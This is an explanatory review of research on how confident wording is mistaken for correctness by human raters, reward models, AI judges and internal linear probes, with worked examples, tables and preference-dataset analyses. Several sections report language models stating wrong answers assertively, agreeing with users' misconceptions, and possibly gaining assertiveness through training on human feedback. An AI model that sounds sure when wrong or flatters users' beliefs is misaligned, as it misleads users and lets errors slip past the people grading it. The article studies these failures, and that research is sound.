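# Confident Tone Mistaken for Correctness in Human Grading and Internal Probes

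## What is confident tone, and how can it be mistaken for correctness?

Confident tone, or assertiveness, is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of what it says. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can sound certain when they are wrong and doubtful when they are right. This matters to readers and also to the people who build the models, who depend on graders to tell good answers from bad ones. A grader can be a person, a second model trained to predict people's choices, or a language model acting as a judge. Researchers also look for signs of correctness inside a model with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input. Any of these graders or probes can respond to how sure an answer sounds rather than to whether it is right.

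### One question, four answers

Take the question of which city is the capital of Australia. It is Canberra, and Sydney is a common mistake. A model could reply in four ways:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The answer is Canberra. | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. |
| Wrong | The answer is Sydney. | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. |

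A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt. The wording of the hedge in the table comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which used it to test automatic graders. According to the paper, a sound grader with some ability at the task should rank the four answers in this order, from best to worst: plain and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, plain and wrong. Hedging makes a right answer slightly worse but improves a wrong one, because it warns the reader. A grader that went by tone alone would rank both plain answers above both hedged ones, putting the plain "Sydney" above the hedged "Canberra".

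People use "confidence" for several properties of an answer. One is tone, which depends on the words and the reader's response to them. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) call this linguistic assertiveness. They had survey respondents rate it from 0 to 10. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact definition from the listener's side. An answer's verbal uncertainty is one minus the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more of it than "Bournemouth". On this definition, a bare statement can sound confident without a word like "certainly".

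Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models report it on a scale from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence). A model can write "The answer is Sydney" and then, when asked, rate its confidence at 4.

Answer evidence is how strongly the model's output favours an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of the option it picked. For free-form answers, they ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the replies agree in meaning. If nine out of ten replies name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer evidence for Sydney is strong, but the answer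 is still wrong because correctness depends on the facts, not on anything in the model.

In practice, these properties are often only weakly related. Across individual questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and answer probability, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.3 between the tone of a model's explanations of political claims and the model's certainty about those claims. They call this certainty "internal", but they measured it by asking the model for a score and rescaling it, so their result relates tone to stated confidence.

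In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated how much answer evidence each hedge reflected in each of 13 models. For a hedge such as "I think", they measured how well each sentence containing it agreed with repeated samples from the model, then averaged the results. This average predicted the agreement for new sentences fairly well on the same dataset, but less well on other datasets for every model. GPT-5's average error, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Even within one model, the same hedge can reflect different amounts of answer evidence on different datasets.

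### The confound

A confound is a property that varies with the one a measurement is meant to capture, so the measurement may respond to it instead. Suppose a test set holds 100 right and 100 wrong answers to geography questions. 80 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones are stated plainly, and the rest are hedged. A grader with no knowledge of geography that marks every plain answer right and every hedged answer wrong will judge 80 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones correctly. Its accuracy is 75%, which looks like modest competence. Users couldn't tell from that score that the same grader would get 50%, the level of chance, on a new set where half of each group is plain, or zero on a set where every wrong answer is plain and every right answer is hedged.

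In real answers, tone is linked to correctness, but the strength of the link is hard to measure. Ji and colleagues scored verbal uncertainty from 0 to 1 on three sets of trivia questions. Wrong answers averaged 0.49 and right ones 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, compared with 0.20 and 0.06 for Mistral 7B. Refusals probably account for much of the gap. In their ordinary output, these models rarely hedged without refusing, so the 0.49 average is hard to explain unless replies like "I don't know" were counted as wrong answers.

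### Raters, reward models and AI judges

The most direct way to grade an answer is to ask a person. Developers show raters a prompt with two answers and record which one each rater prefers. These records are called preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that these labels are not ground truth, because raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. The data also leaves out the reason for each choice. A rater who picked the plain "Canberra" over the hedged "Sydney" may have known the capital or may have liked how the plain answer sounded, and the dataset entry is the same in both cases.

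The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some known biases of raters, including preferences for long answers and flattery. Another is prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on which answer raters choose. Prefix bias may be relevant to tone, since a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but" usually comes first.

Human ratings are expensive, so developers use them to train a reward model, which can then score any number of answers. They train the chatbot itself to produce answers that score high. In the standard design, a language model processes the prompt and the answer together, and a small added component, the head, turns the numbers computed at the last token into a single score by means of a weighted sum. Only differences between scores carry meaning. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the Bradley–Terry model,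 a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The training loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points below, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and the pairs that the model has in the wrong order have the strongest effect.

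This formula has no term for correctness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as standing for whatever aspects of a response the raters were using on the answers they saw. The problem can arise even if raters don't care about tone. If the answers they chose for good reasons also tended to be plainly worded, a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring plain wording higher.

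An AI judge is a language model that receives written instructions, a question and usually two answers, and returns a verdict. It needs no preference data of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an influential early prompt for such a judge, from the chatbot test MT-Bench. The prompt lists accuracy as a factor along with helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail. It tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but gives no instruction about confident wording.

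### Linear probes

A probe works on a language model's activations, which are the vectors the model computes for every token at each layer. A model often has a few dozen layers, and in one of moderate size each activation is a list of a few thousand numbers. That list can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in the space is a vector along which some property varies, so that points further along it belong to, say, more formal text. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a property from the total. The weights define a direction in the space.

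Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used a typical probing procedure. They gave four small open models medical questions, each with an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, at every second layer. They fitted probes on 400 medical facts, each in a right and a wrong version, and tested the probes on another 100.

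There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression adjusts them until the weighted sum, put through the same S-shaped function as in the reward model's formula, gives high probabilities to right answers and low ones to wrong answers. The simpler difference-of-means method subtracts the average activations of the wrong answers from those of the right answers. A new answer counts as right if it falls on the right-answer side of the midpoint between the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every example and can find a better dividing line when the centres are a poor guide. The two methods performed about equally well for Mishra and colleagues.

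Either method finds a direction for whatever the labels track. Ji and colleagues sorted questions by how doubtful the model's answers sounded, then took the difference of means between the two extremes to get a direction for tone. Labels of correctness should give a direction for truth, but if tone and truth are correlated in the data, that direction may mix the two.

A toy example shows how badly a probe can mix tone with truth. Each activation consists of two numbers. The truth number is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the tone number is +3 for plain answers and −3 for hedged ones. In the earlier example's 200 answers, 80 of the 100 right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones are plain. The right answers average (1, 1.8) and the wrong ones (−1, −1.2), so the difference of means is (2, 3). A hedged right answer, at (1, −3), scores 2 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −7, while a plain wrong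 answer, at (−1, 3), scores +7. The threshold is 0.9, midway between the average scores of the right and wrong answers, so the probe accepts every plain answer and rejects every hedged one. The earlier grader who knows no geography makes the same decisions, with the same 75% accuracy. The truth number alone would have sorted all 200 answers correctly.

Logistic regression would do better on this example, because it learns by reducing its errors and can eliminate them using the truth number. But it offers no general protection. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) contains a proof about a closely related linear classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under the proof's assumptions, this probe puts some weight on a correlated feature even when the intended concept separates the classes perfectly. The correlated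 feature only has to predict the label for a few special points.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what a probe has found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, reviews one kind of safeguard, control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. Mishra and colleagues used a similar check, training a probe on shuffled labels. Such checks can detect when a probe's accuracy comes from its own flexibility, but not when it comes from a confound, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both truth and tone.

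### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between expressed confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual error measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which five are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.15.

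AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means the score tends to rank wrong answers higher. AUROC depends only on ranking, so halving every score would not change it but could ruin the calibration. The tone-only grader also has an AUROC of 0.75 on its first set of 200 answers.

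To apply either measure to tone, someone first has to turn wording into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid online workers to rate hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the ratings. The scale is rough. The researchers concede that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably get 30% or 70%. They then measured how well wording separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with refusals counting as zero confidence:

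| Model | AUROC of tone, question alone | AUROC of tone, with an instruction to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The link between tone and correctness depends on the prompt and varies across these 2025 models, and that variation is more informative than any single value. A grader that relied on tone would look capable on Claude Sonnet 4's answers with the hedging instruction, but would be close to guessing on GPT-5's.

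### Why graders and probes belong together

Raters read an answer's words and probes read activations, but researchers fit or check both on answers in which tone and truth are correlated. The two are also mathematically similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes training a reward model as logistic regression on differences in reward. The reward model's final layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of activations, so the difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the differences between two activation vectors. The head is in effect a linear probe trained on raters' choices instead of facts, though training a reward model usually also changes the layers beneath the head, while training a probe does not. The natural test for both raters and probes is a set of answers like the four about Australia, in which tone and correctness vary independently.

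Research on the two sides mostly examines different things. Fein and colleagues change an answer's tone by putting a hedge in front of it. Most probing studies of confidence instead examine stated confidence, and test whether the direction for the number a model reports differs from the direction for correctness. Ji and colleagues, who study a tone direction, are an exception. In the data of Ghafouri and colleagues, the correlation between tone and stated confidence is only 0.3, so a finding about the reported number is at best indirect evidence about how a probe responds to tone.

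## How far does a confident tone change what people judge to be correct?

Confident wording can make a reader think an answer is more likely to be right (judged correctness), score it higher than another answer (preference), or act on it without checking (reliance). It can have some of these effects without the others. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia might think "It's Sydney" and "It's probably Sydney" are equally likely to be right, but prefer the first because it reads better, and look up the answer only after seeing the second. A large effect on one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others, and experiments differ in which outcomes they measure.

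### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what human ratings capture, since developers were using them to compare and train chatbots. They tested models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. Their first experiment covered 900 texts, consisting of summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the score from the errors. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and errors in reporting what the prompt said lowered it much less.

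This could mean that raters care little about facts. A second experiment pointed to another explanation, which is that crowdworkers overlook most factual errors.

The researchers varied the tone of the answers with instructions that the crowdworkers never saw. In one, they asked the model to sound cautious, defensive and unsure, as though it knew little about the subject. In another, they asked it to be authoritative and persuasive, as though it knew the subject very well. In two more, they asked for simple or complex language, and they left some answers with no added instruction. Five models produced 1,500 outputs in all. One group of crowdworkers scored quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

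The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers really contained. To estimate the true rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. These are the shares of answers that each side marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
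| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, about a fifth for answers written with no added instruction, and less than a tenth for assertive ones. The pattern was similar for errors in which an answer misstated the prompt.

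The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

### How much of the gap is due to tone?

The hidden instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. That answer is worse regardless of tone, and is a natural result of telling a model to act as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Refusals also rose, from 3.5% with no added instruction to 24% with the cautious one. Hosking and colleagues removed refusals before comparing error rates, but the remaining cautious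 answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. A crowdworker with three minutes has less to check in such an answer, and may catch more of its errors for that reason alone.

The comparison of rates also doesn't show whether the crowdworkers marked the right answers. If they flagged 7% of the cautious answers but picked the wrong ones, their rate would be closer to the true rate even though they were no better at detecting errors. The first experiment gives some reason to suspect this. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these as factually wrong more often, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts. An answer that sounds ignorant could be marked down in the same way, in which case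 tone would matter as one part of a general impression of quality.

The "experts" in the study were its three authors, who had written the hidden instructions and had a hypothesis about the result. They acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. The samples were also small, since the 300 examples cover five conditions and each percentage is therefore based on about 60 answers at most. The rates of 12.5% and 24.6% are consistent with counts of 6 in 48 and 14 in 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers grew from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. That change is less likely to be due to chance, but by a rough calculation it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

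The study's best-known figure on preference is a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its quality score. The correlation doesn't show whether assertive wording raises the score or whether answers that are good in other ways come across as assured. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because raters judged how assertive *and persuasive* each answer was, under the heading "Persuasiveness", and people may well find a good answer persuasive because it is good. Refusals could also strengthen the correlation, because they score badly and rarely sound assertive.

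The averages for each instruction are better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the instructions. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than those with no added instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. The penalty for caution is therefore clearer than any reward for assertiveness, but part of that penalty may be for refusals and feigned ignorance.

Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues suggested that Llama 2's training on human feedback might have raised its assertiveness more than its quality. They called this preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

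### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found a similar pattern in judgments of human advisers. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme adviser was overconfident, giving probabilities that were too close to 0 or 100%. In all three, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser.

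The later experiments looked at why. The adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many forecasts they thought were "categorically correct", meaning on the right side of 50%. If a stock rises, forecasts that gave it a 95% chance and a 60% chance of rising are both categorically correct, so a more extreme forecast doesn't count for more on this measure. The students' impressions of knowledge and accuracy were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the underlying assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

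If this account also holds for chatbots, raters first judge how correct an answer is, and their preference follows from that judgment. Whether developers asked raters which answer was better or which was more accurate would then make little difference, because confidence would affect both judgments.

This result may not apply to the tone of chatbot answers. The advisers stated their confidence in numbers rather than through tone. The students also evaluated a person over a series of forecasts, whereas a rater of chatbot answers usually compares two replies to one prompt. None of the experiments on model answers discussed below asked people to choose between two answers that differed only in tone. Large preference datasets offer some evidence on such choices, but most of it is correlational.

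### Judged correctness when the answer stays the same

Later experiments kept the answer the same and varied the wording around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that three models gave by default, and they tended to overestimate how often the models were right. In the second, 179 new participants read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write with low, medium or high confidence, each at three lengths.

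The participants' estimates varied with the wording and rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations were no more accurate. Length is therefore also a confound, and Hosking and colleagues didn't hold it fixed. Steyvers and colleagues could separate it from tone because they tested every combination of the two. But the models wrote a new explanation for each combination, so the reasons given for an answer might have changed along with the tone.

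Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the wording more tightly. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model explain step by step why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable. They planted a flaw in most of the explanations: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Then they set the tone by swapping words and phrases, using ones such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in a confident one. Each of 800 participants saw a single explanation in a randomly chosen tone and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

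Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. In a regression, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. The effect of tone was statistically significant but not large, and most of it came from confident words rather than hedges.

These percentages probably include false alarms. Participants reported errors in 58% of the flawed explanations on average and in 16% of the sound ones. The three figures for tone average 46%, which is too low for flawed explanations alone but close to what a mixture of all four kinds of explanation would give. Confident wording therefore made people less willing to object to an explanation, which is different from making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though either effect lets more errors through.

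Tone had no detectable effect on the other two questions in the experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the model's verdict averaged 3.70 for hedged explanations and 3.78 for confident ones, and willingness to trust the system with similar judgments averaged 2.56 and 2.70. This fits poorly with a simple confidence heuristic, under which a speaker who sounds surer should also earn more trust. Moral questions may be a special case, because participants could compare the verdict with their own view and had less need to rely on the model's tone.

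*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates tone from its effects. It used recorded games in which a person described puzzle pieces to GPT-4.1, which chose and placed them. The person couldn't see which piece the model had picked. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 new participants, who took the person's point of view. For each move, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident the model sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece, then chose whether to accept the move.

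The moves were the same for everyone, but the messages differed between groups. One group read messages with a precise description of the chosen piece. Another read the same descriptions, with a hedge added to about half of the wrong moves. The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could aim the hedges perfectly. A third group read messages with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide and led to hedges on some correct moves. The table compares the moves that received a hedge with the same moves as seen by the group that read no hedges:

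| Move | Wording | Sounds confident (0–100) | Judged likely correct (0–100) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No hedge | 86.5 | 63.4 | 59% |
| Wrong | Hedged | 36.3 | 46.1 | 34% |
| Right | No hedge | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87% |
| Right | Hedged | 35.2 | 59.3 | 49% |

A hedge lowered apparent confidence by about 50 points and judged correctness by about 20. Participants noticed the tone but gave it only partial weight when judging correctness. They gave it at least as much weight when the move was right as when it was wrong, and there is no sign that they could tell a deserved hedge from an undeserved one. The figures for right moves come from only 13 moves, and the researchers treated them as descriptive.

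### Reliance

Acceptance of a move is a measure of reliance, and in the puzzle experiment it fell by 25 points for wrong moves with a hedge and by even more for right ones. Other researchers have measured reliance with almost no content at all, by showing people only the opening words of an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, report the share of people who would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases:

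| Opening phrase | Would rely on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, as they would with about 25 judgments per phrase, so the 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little. A sample that small matters less for the full range, from 4% to 96%, which is much wider than anything in the experiments with complete answers, probably because people had little besides the phrase to judge by.

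Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task to compare languages. They gave 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese very hard geography questions in English and in the other language. For each question, participants saw an opening such as "I think it's…" and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look the answer up later. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 88% and 96% for "I'm sure" and "I am certain" in the earlier study, so reliance depends heavily on the participants and the set-up.

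Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of marked opening, including hedges, when they read in Japanese than when they read in English. Mild hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, and readers may hear less doubt in them. The models that Rathi and colleagues tested hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect Japanese readers, because they discounted the hedges.

To estimate the harm, the researchers multiplied the reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o (2024), this gives a 7.5% chance in English and an 11.7% chance in Japanese that a strongly worded answer is wrong and someone relies on it. The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. This held in the task because participants never saw an answer, but a reader who sees a wrong answer may find it implausible and reject it.

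People relied on answers with bare openings such as "The answer is…" even more than on answers with emphatic ones. A model therefore doesn't need words like "definitely" to be believed, and unhedged errors matter most. They are also the most common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers were unhedged, and that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

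Hedges can reduce people's reliance on an AI without improving their decisions, because people who trust all hedged answers less will reject more correct answers as well as more errors. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges help in a preregistered experiment with 404 participants. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of the groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

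First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", reduced participants' confidence in the system and their agreement with its answers. Participants who saw them also gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to less reliance on the AI's wrong answers, though some of that reliance remained. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…", had weaker effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant. Readers may take the impersonal wording as a comment on the state of medical knowledge rather than on the AI's answer.

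Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate. Simply rejecting hedged answers more often would not have this effect, because on yes-or-no questions it would lose as many right answers as it gained. Participants must have had some way of telling which answers to reject. They could use any resource they liked, so a hedge may have prompted them to look things up.

The puzzle experiment supports this reading, since its participants had nothing to look up. The model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.50 on the moves they judged, so the hedges based on it were close to random. With these hedges, acceptance fell from 57% to 50% for wrong moves and from 79% to 60% for right moves. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern fits people only becoming warier. Perfectly aimed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves to 36%, while acceptance of right moves was 74%. Poelitz and colleagues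 concluded that the benefit comes from targeting hedges accurately, not from hedging itself.

### Knowledge, time and access to evidence

Most of these experiments deliberately used questions that participants couldn't answer unaided. Steyvers and colleagues included professional-level exam questions, Rathi and colleagues chose the hardest geography questions on a trivia site, and Kim and colleagues picked medical questions for the same reason. This helps isolate tone, but it also means the measured effects come from readers who had little else to judge by. The experiments don't show whether a doctor grading medical answers would respond less to tone, because none of them varied expertise and tone together.

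Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained and better motivated annotators. Their comparison between crowdworkers and researchers can't test that idea, because the two groups differed in knowledge, motivation and awareness of the hypothesis.

There is even less evidence on the role of time. Park and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under a minute, and the median participant spent 6.8 minutes on one explanation. Dropping other fast responses left error detection rates about the same, so haste alone is unlikely to explain why people missed so many flaws. However, this check did not measure how tone affected detection.

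Access to sources doesn't remove the influence of tone. Participants in the medical experiment could search for anything, and first-person hedges still changed how often they agreed with the AI. Sources did give them a useful way to act on their doubts. The crowdworkers who graded assertive answers in 2023 were also allowed to search, and they reported almost no factual errors in those answers.

Showing people direct evidence works better than allowing them to look for it. In the puzzle experiment, another group read the model's original messages, without precise descriptions or hedges, but could see the board and the piece the model had placed. They accepted 30% of wrong moves, compared with 78% in a group that read the same messages without seeing the board. The two groups gave similar average ratings of how confident the model sounded, 83 and 86. People who could see the mistake recognised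 the confident tone but mostly weren't swayed by it. Nobody who saw the board read a hedged message, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hedge would still have made them doubt a move they could see was right.

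## What do preference datasets reward when answers differ in tone?

Preference datasets show which patterns a reward model could learn from raters' choices. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because nobody varied the tone of the answers on purpose.

### From choices to weights

Researchers usually start by having a language model compare the two answers in each pair on a list of features. For assertiveness, the label is +1 if answer A is more assertive, −1 if answer B is, and 0 if they are about equal. The researchers then fit a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from the labels:

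P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the label for one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. This is the reward model's formula with a weighted sum of named features in place of the difference between two scores. Suppose the weights are 0.24 for assertiveness and 0.20 for truthfulness. If answer A is more assertive than answer B and equal in every other way, a rater has a 56% chance of choosing A. If A is also less truthful, the sum falls to 0.04 and the chance falls to 51%.

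Each regression weight describes what one feature adds when the other labelled features are equal. Some chatbot leaderboards use the same idea to adjust for length and formatting. The regression can't control for features that nobody labelled.

### Truthfulness and assertiveness

Sharma, Tong and colleagues used this method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) to test whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic that records crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from the "helpfulness" part for 23 features. The fitted regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

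No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. All else being equal, answers were more likely to be chosen if they were truthful or if they matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the strongest predictors, but authoritativeness was sometimes stronger when the researchers repeated the analysis without part of the data or without one of the features. In this dataset, then, assertiveness predicted choices about as well as any other feature did.

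The "authoritative and assertive" label covers more than confident tone. GPT-4 had to say which answer fit the label better, and the prompt described it as confident, commanding or forceful writing that may lack nuance. "The answer is Canberra" sounds confident without being commanding. The list had no feature for hedges or refusals.

The list also included how persuasive, well written and logically sound an answer was, and these features may have accounted for some of the effect of tone. If a confident tone wins votes by making an answer more persuasive, a regression that holds persuasiveness fixed removes that part of the effect, and the weight for authoritativeness will be too small.

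The weight for truthfulness is an average over questions raters could judge and questions they couldn't. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply to a user who believed one of them, one explaining the mistake and the other convincingly agreeing with it. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. A dataset can therefore favour truth overall but only weakly on difficult questions, where raters have little to go on besides the writing.

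### Counting hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of the earlier reliance figures for opening phrases, also looked for hedges in preference data. It covered four datasets, which included answers to questions, summaries and chatbot conversations. The researchers marked which texts contained hedges and which contained emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", then compared chosen with rejected texts:

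| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic phrases | 2.72% | 2.95% |

At these rates, 10,000 pairs would include 447 hedged texts that won and 502 that lost, so a hedged text won 47% of the time. By the same calculation, a text with an emphatic phrase won 48% of the time. Both kinds of wording did slightly worse than average, and the difference between them is tiny.

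When the researchers compared the types of text directly, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The paper concludes that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The lack of bias towards certainty is well supported, since emphatic phrases gave no advantage over plain text. The bias against uncertainty is less secure, because hedged and emphatic texts lost to plain ones by the same margin. Only the comparison between hedged and emphatic texts suggests a special penalty for doubt.

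These raw counts don't control for correctness or any other feature. Some of the hedges may not express the model's own uncertainty. In a summary, for example, the "might" in "she might move to Leeds" may come from the original text.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

A list of features written beforehand can miss features nobody thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the features. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that must reconstruct its input from a few active features, on these differences. About four of its 32 features were active for each pair.

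At that point a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what distinguished the answers. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the resulting labels correlated with its values. Finally, they ran a regression for each feature to estimate how much it changed an answer's chance of winning. The regressions controlled for length but not for the other features.

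They analysed seven datasets. Six of them had features related to confidence or doubt, including these:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
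| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
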